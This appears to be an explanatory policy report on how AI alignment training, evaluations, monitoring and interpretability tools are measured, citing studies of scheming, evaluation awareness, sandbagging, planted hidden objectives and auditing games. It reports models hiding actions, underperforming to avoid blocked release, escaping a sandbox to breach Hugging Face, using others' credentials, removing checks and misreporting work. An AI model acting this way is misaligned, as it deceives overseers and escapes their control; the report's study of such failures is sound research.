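The alternatives to the Safety Report are mostly worse. A single study can contain a mistake that nobody has caught yet, as with the lie detector whose threshold Cooney and colleagues had to correct. A company has an obvious motive for what it announces. Famous people signed the open letter to President Biden, but at least one signatory had not checked the sentence about the black box. The Safety Report cites sources for its claims, so an analyst can find the study behind each one and check what the researchers tested. Developers saw the drafts, and the report still states that their safeguards fail.

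The assessments are more reliable about what methods cannot do than about how well they work. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a safeguard gives no guarantee. Showing that a safeguard works well enough for a power station or a benefits office requires measuring how often it fails in similar conditions, which these reports rarely do. The assessments therefore give strong grounds for objecting to a draft treaty that assumes inspectors can confirm the removal of dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model. If a company cites "effective" chain-of-thought monitoring in a licence application, they offer only weak support, and the regulator should ask for the monitoring's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

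Even so, existing methods can be a reasonable basis for regulation. Casper and Mindermann write that these methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that people can remove. Legislators could require developers to filter such material out of their training data now, without waiting for an explanation of how the models work.

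## How far does alignment training work, and how is that measured?

Alignment training works well against failures that developers can describe and test for. In one experiment it cut a kind of dishonest behaviour about thirtyfold. Nobody has shown how much of that improvement lasts in ordinary use, because the tests cover only failures that someone thought of and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The official assessments give no error rates, so the evidence has to come from the experiments and from what OpenAI's models did in 2026.

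### What preference training optimises

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model typically writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites roughly 300,000 pairs for Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open-weight models, and more than 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

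Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Developers then adjust the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the original model. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a language model optimized too strongly for its scores ends up writing strange answers that the reward model overrates.

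Some developers skip the reward model and train the model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. Others replace the human raters with an AI system that compares answers against written principles. Using an AI judge costs less and lets developers collect far more judgements, but the model also learns any mistake that the judge makes regularly.

All these versions reward approval rather than truth, so a chatbot can learn to praise a faulty haiku. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post hostile to the company, attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

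### Training a model to reason about written rules

OpenAI also uses a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Developers give a model a request and the rules, and have it write out reasoning that applies them. A judge model, which also has the rules, selects the good examples. Developers then train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards final answers that the judge model rates as compliant.

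This method first trains the model to imitate reasoning that applies the rules, then rewards it for answers that the judge considers compliant. Developers hope that a rule will cover cases that the training examples don't. A model that has only seen raters reject lies about medicine may not learn to avoid lying in expense reports, but a ban on deception covers both. The rules in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it cannot comply with the rules. OpenAI found that the trained models quoted these rules on unfamiliar tasks.

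### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Suppose a company trains two bookkeeping agents, one that never falsifies records and one that falsifies them only when it expects no one to check. A grader checks every record during training, so both agents behave identically and earn the same reward, and training does nothing to turn the second agent into the first. Their behavior differs only when they work somewhere that looks unmonitored.

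Written rules do not remove this problem, because a model can cite a rule for the same reason the second bookkeeper keeps honest records. OpenAI points out that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it.

Training a model to do one thing can also change its other behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks. They conclude that learning to cheat on such tasks can lead to "egregious emergent misalignment", meaning bad behaviour well beyond the cheating. OpenAI researchers found no sign of this misalignment when they ran some of the same tests on a version of the company's o3 model, but that model had rarely cheated successfully in training.

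### The Apollo–OpenAI study

The clearest measurement of alignment training comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. They studied scheming, which OpenAI defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Since nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

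Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on the anti-scheming rules and tested them in 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built the evaluations independently, with different methods, so that the models could not do well by memorising the training tasks.

The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The models were not trained on the test tasks, so this large drop is good evidence that the training generalised to some extent. However, OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would still act covertly about 40 times in 10,000 tasks if those tasks were like the tests.

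The improvement was smaller in a test on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, such as those where the model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. In that test, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two results are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognize they are being tested. The researchers tested its effect by editing the models' chains of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they inserted it. Evaluation awareness also rose after the anti-scheming training, so part of the thirtyfold fall may have come from the models noticing the test more often.

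### Evaluation awareness grew before any safety training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report results from a stretch of o3's original training that rewarded only skill at tasks, before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The increase was not a side effect of the anti-scheming training, which was a separate run.

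A plausible explanation is that working out how a task will be graded helps a model score well, whatever the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this wider habit metagaming. It includes reasoning about hidden graders, rewards and monitors, whether or not the model is right about them.

Their comparison of o3 at the end of this stretch with the released model shows that the later training had uneven effects. In one test, the model has recorded readings over a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another, the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking its release. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%. The improvement in the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have become honest or may have stopped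 writing its calculations down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell these apart.

### OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment

In December 2026, OpenAI described three kinds of evidence that it collects about alignment.

**Fixed tests** are set tasks with defined criteria that OpenAI repeats on each new model. The tests for GPT-6.2, released in November, check whether agents get around restrictions, hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests make it easy to see whether a known problem has improved, but they cannot find a problem that nobody has identified, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

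A model that recognises it is being tested can score higher or lower than it would in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick.

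So an analyst cannot correct a test score by assuming that test awareness always makes the model look better. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so their ranking was more trustworthy than their scores. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, and six models is a small sample.

Sometimes a test is uninformative because the model recognises it as a test. Apollo said it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, citing how often the model recognised tests, as Ivanov noted on a forum when the model came out. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Building tests from real internal transcripts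 helps, but the next generation of models may recognise settings that fooled the last one.

**Observing models at work** can reveal failures that no test was looking for. OpenAI monitors models during training and when its own staff use them. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, a failure of memory rather than motive, and that training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

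OpenAI states several limits on this evidence. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare. When a safeguard blocks an action, it is impossible to see what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff also use models differently from a hospital or a bank. To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has different models continue the same anonymised conversations while another model simulates the software they use. However, inconsistencies in the simulation can again reveal to the models that they are being tested.

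**AI auditors** are agents that deliberately search for a model's failures. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch how the model responds and try again. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that stood in their way, and replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and do not show how often a failure happens in real use. An auditor may also find nothing because it searched badly. OpenAI nevertheless plans to make these audits a core part of its safety cases.

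### Can AI systems do the alignment training themselves?

If alignment training takes skilled people a long time, it may fall behind as models improve. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could take over some of the work. They chose ten kinds of failure, including flattery, deception, unsupported claims, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they set five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read the research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received the model's scores on three to five public tests, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge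 or ability to follow instructions.

The agents improved all ten. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the improvements closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, which leaves about three quarters of the gap at the low end.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose their own methods, giving each person up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

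This comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and reported the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' result upwards. The scoring rule adds to the advantage because it multiplies the improvements on the separate tests together and takes a root, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on three tests and none of it on a fourth scores zero. An agent could see the zero and repair the method, but a person could not. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

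The result is still useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

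They then tried something closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full training. But the agent had been working to improve the score on the same auditing tool that produced the final figure, and the tool covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which o3 became more aware of being tested.

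They chose failures with public tests because the tests could show whether a fix had worked. Much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident they had aligned a model when they had not.

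### What the Hugging Face attack shows

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI says the models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity test and went looking for information about it. The attack resembles metagaming carried into action, but this does not prove that it has the same cause as o3's habit.

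The attack shows that whatever alignment training these models had received did not keep them within their task. It is weaker evidence about the training a finished product receives, because the models were still in internal testing, on a task that called for hacking skills. One attack is also not enough to estimate a failure rate.

The evidence about containment is more direct. An isolated environment should contain a model regardless of how well its training has worked, and this one did not. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and network controls, expanded its monitoring and strengthened alignment training. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI also required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

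In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies, and it paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that show a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has yet tested that claim.

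In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Regulators have good reason to require safeguards that don't depend on alignment. For example, cutting a model's internet connection works, if engineers do it properly, even when the model's training has failed in a way that no test detected.

### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shows

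OpenAI said in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what work it had done. This is evidence in favour of testing, because the company's own evaluations found a problem in a finished model before release and the company acted on them.

It is also evidence that alignment training involves trade-offs. Jain said that keeping a model within its scope conflicts with training it to persist when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while training it to persist can teach it to push past obstacles that someone put there on purpose. Progress can therefore reverse from one model to the next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra kept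 within its scope more reliably than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users, which is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested), so the similar scores may not mean that the two models behave alike outside tests.

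Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including Apollo, access to its internal models and training data. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

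## What can interpretability tools see inside a model, and what do they miss?

Two models can score equally well on every alignment test even though one has only learned to hide its faults. Interpretability researchers hope to tell them apart by reading their weights and activations. By late 2026, their tools can identify individual concepts inside some very large models and sometimes trace the steps behind a single answer. But every tool misses part of the model, and nobody knows how much of what matters is in that part. Finding a dangerous pattern is therefore useful evidence, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

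### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe gives a score for one property, so it detects only what somebody thought to look for. Researchers test it on labelled examples that were not used to train it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. For instance, a probe that detects a user's nationality does not show that nationality affected the model's answer.

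A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to improve a standard version, which works like this:

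x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed pattern of activations. Each f is that feature's strength for this input, which is either zero or positive, and b is a fixed starting point. Training minimises the loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, with λ setting its size. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from copying x by mixing thousands of features that mean nothing in particular. As a result, most strengths are zero, and the few features that remain often stand for things people recognise.

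The penalty on feature strength also distorts the reconstruction. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 5 rebuilds x exactly, and if λ is 0.5 the loss is 0 + 2.5 = 2.5. A strength of 4.75 leaves an error of 0.0625 but reduces the penalty to 2.375, so the loss is 2.4375. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors the less accurate reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to reduce this kind of side effect, but sparse reconstructions of real models still leave something out.

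The autoencoder lists features and their strengths but doesn't name them. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having another AI system summarise those texts. To check the name, they suppress or strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the name.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

Attribution graphs show how features combine to produce a particular answer. To draw them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a block of the model's units, whereas an autoencoder copies activations, but their training objectives have the same two parts. They then substituted the transcoder for those units to get a replacement model built from features. For a given prompt, they calculated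 how much each feature contributes to each later one. The graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When prompted with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

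The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt.

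The method leaves two kinds of gap. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce the original model, the researchers add an "error node" to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret its contents. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, a process called attention, so it can show what the model did with those words but not why it drew on them. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues had a small model complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" showed almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it affected the answer through attention.

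When circuit tracing works, a trained researcher can often identify the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes the method available to outsiders for use on popular open-weight models.

### Steering a model by changing its activations

In the Dallas test, researchers changed activations to check an explanation. The same technique can control a model, and researchers then call it steering. They choose a direction v, such as the difference between a model's activations on polite and rude text, and add a multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs:

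h → h + αv

In steering, researchers push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and the number α sets how hard they push. This changes the model's behaviour but does not produce a description of the model. To check the result, researchers push equally hard in a random direction, which should not have the same effect, and look for damage to the model's other abilities.

Steering is often a less effective way to control a model than simpler methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods. A company that wants a politer chatbot may do better to ask for politeness in the instructions. Steering is more useful for testing whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is right.

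### Putting activations into words

Reading features and graphs takes training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a tool that produces ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information.

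That idea would fail if the two copies developed a private code that hid information in ordinary words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' plain meaning.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour followed. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it had already settled on "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the edited description into an activation, and steered the model with the difference from the original. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some completions made little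 sense.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Anyone can catch an invented source by reading the passage, but an invented claim about what the model was planning is much harder to catch, and a regulator would care most about that kind of claim. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

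### Anthropic's July 2026 paper

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for a narrower kind of content, the concepts that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the chance of each word appearing, immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand text samples separates the model's general readiness to say a word from what is specific to one prompt. For a new activation, the lens outputs a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these words capture.

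In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. The copied sentence did not mention fruit, but "orange" ranked first on the lens's list. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when they replaced the activation pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

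They then separated the J-space part of the model's representation of each concept, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, from the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text, across a band of layers, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions. But heavy suppression cut its accuracy to almost zero on questions that required two steps of reasoning, like the Dallas one.

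Gurnee and colleagues did most of this work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. They don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is encouraging for the method but doesn't confirm the findings about Claude.

The lens can read only concepts named by a single word or word fragment, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It finds little in the first third of the model's layers, perhaps because there is little to find or because it cannot read those layers. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists.

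The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, in which the brain makes a thought conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, so an analyst should not cite the paper as evidence that it does.

### How much of a model the tools cover

Anthropic has published several measurements of coverage:

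| Date | What the researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | How often the replacement model's likeliest next word matched the original's (Ameisen and colleagues) | An 18-layer research model | 50% |
| March 2025 | Share of prompts on which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| May 2026 | Share of the variation in one layer's activations that the written descriptions preserved (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 60% to 80% |
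| July 2026 | Share of the variation in activations that the J-space accounted for (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% |

The 50% figure is the most direct measure of what a model loses when it runs on a reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues counted only words that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. On those words, the replacement model gave a different answer half the time. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but those nodes restore the part that nobody can interpret. If a company says its interpretable copy matches the original model perfectly, an analyst should ask whether it has added such corrections.

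Variation is how far activations differ from their average. A tool that always guessed the average would score 0%, and one that reproduced the activations perfectly would score 100%. A score of 60% to 80% does not mean that researchers understand that share of what the model does. The score applies to one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and some of the descriptions behind it contain false claims. The J-space result shows that a small share of the variation can matter a lot, so a dangerous plan could be in the 20% to 40% that the descriptions miss.

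The four rows measure different things, so the table does not show progress from 50% to 80% in a year. All the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The one-quarter figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of which graphs were satisfactory. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

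In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic research on them. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether the autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Simple probes on the model's raw activations did better than the autoencoder's features and took very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

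*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar result with a broader comparison. It compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. The feature-based probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe how promising early results disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong conventional method for comparison. They also doubt that accurate reconstruction is a good guide to usefulness, which is another reason for caution about coverage percentages.

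The sparse autoencoder probably does worse because it discards part of each activation, while a probe on the raw activations can use all of it. The probe also has an advantage in this kind of test because the researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder could be more useful to someone who does not know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that tools that start without a hypothesis are useful because thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest step.

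There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders can help find unknown problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites studies in which features helped researchers remove bias from a classifier and identify undesirable features in a model trained on people's preferences. But each study examined a single example, and some compared the tool with alternatives more carefully than others. The negative results give a company good reason to prefer probes for monitoring known kinds of misuse, but they do not settle whether sparse autoencoders can help find problems no one has identified yet.

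Many researchers now judge interpretability by its practical results. Orgad and colleagues propose asking whether a finding led someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. They complain that many studies use small models and examine only the next word a model predicts, while users receive whole answers from large models.

### Finding a dangerous feature, and finding none

Suppose a government inspector examines 1,000 AI models that help officials choose between bids for public contracts. Someone has secretly trained 200 of them to favour one supplier whenever a contract involves a bridge. The inspector's interpretability tool detects this rule in 30% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented.

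The tool flags 60 of the 200 rigged models and 8 of the 800 honest ones. A flagged model has an 88% chance of being rigged, up from 20% before the inspection, so the inspector has good reason to keep it out of use and investigate.

The tool finds nothing in the other 932 models, of which 140 are rigged. A model with a clean result therefore has a 15% chance of being rigged, compared with 20% before the inspection. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that if their own method found no problems, this would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

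Inspecting each model again may not help much. If the tool has no feature for the rule, the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. If each new prompt instead had an independent 30% chance of exposing the rule, ten prompts would expose it 97% of the time. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so an inspector who never asks about a bridge may never see the model use the rule.

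A behaviour deliberately trained into a model can also arise through more than one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed weakly to this answer, while ordinary recipe features contributed more strongly, which suggests that training had also made suggesting chocolate a habit. If training had produced only the habit, a search for features representing a hidden goal might have found nothing.

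Gurnee and colleagues later tested the Jacobian lens on a model with the same planted goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's lists even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the goal. But they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so automatic that it no longer passes through the J-space, and they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring alignment.

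A positive finding needs checking too, because a fraud feature may be active only because the model is reading about fraud. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's lists after the model had read documents about cheating, but before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. At that stage, the words were better evidence of what the model had learned than of what it would do. An inspector can test whether a feature contributes to suspicious behaviour by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

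In the invented example, if a tool exposed 90% of rigged models, a model it found clean would still have about a one in 40 chance of being rigged. An official who receives a clean result therefore needs to know how often the tool finds deliberately planted behaviours, which the share of activations it reconstructs does not measure. If that rate is unknown, a law could reasonably require further investigation when a tool finds something dangerous, but it should not treat a clean result as grounds for a licence.

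## Can a model audit rest on interpretability evidence?

A model audit cannot yet rest on interpretability evidence alone. When researchers planted hidden faults in models and asked auditors to find them, interpretability tools helped with some models, made no difference with others and sometimes produced false alarms. Auditors can use these tools to decide what to test, but not yet to certify how a model reaches its decisions.

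### What an audit needs that research does not

A researcher can learn something from a tool that works on one model and fails on the next, but an auditor's finding has to serve people who took no part in the audit, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow a product. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) sets out the basic requirement that two auditors should reach the same conclusion. If two accountants apply accepted methods to the same books, and one finds the company solvent while the other finds it bankrupt, lenders cannot rely on either finding.

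An audit also needs known rates of missed faults and false alarms, and enough access to the model. Access is a particular problem for interpretability because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, companies often keep the weights of their most powerful models private.

### Games with a planted objective

Measuring how often auditors miss a fault requires knowing that the fault is there. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault, and others look for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with the model that tended to put chocolate in recipes, which its researchers had also trained to conceal its objective of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams with different access to the model's weights and training data looked for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them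 found it.

The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the value of better access from the teams' skill, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

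Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning its auditing game. An outside auditor who received the weights but not the training data could not do that search. The researchers also developed their auditing agents on the same game they used to test them, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic's game included no innocent models, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did include some. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. To confuse the blue team, the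 red team also gave some of the five harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

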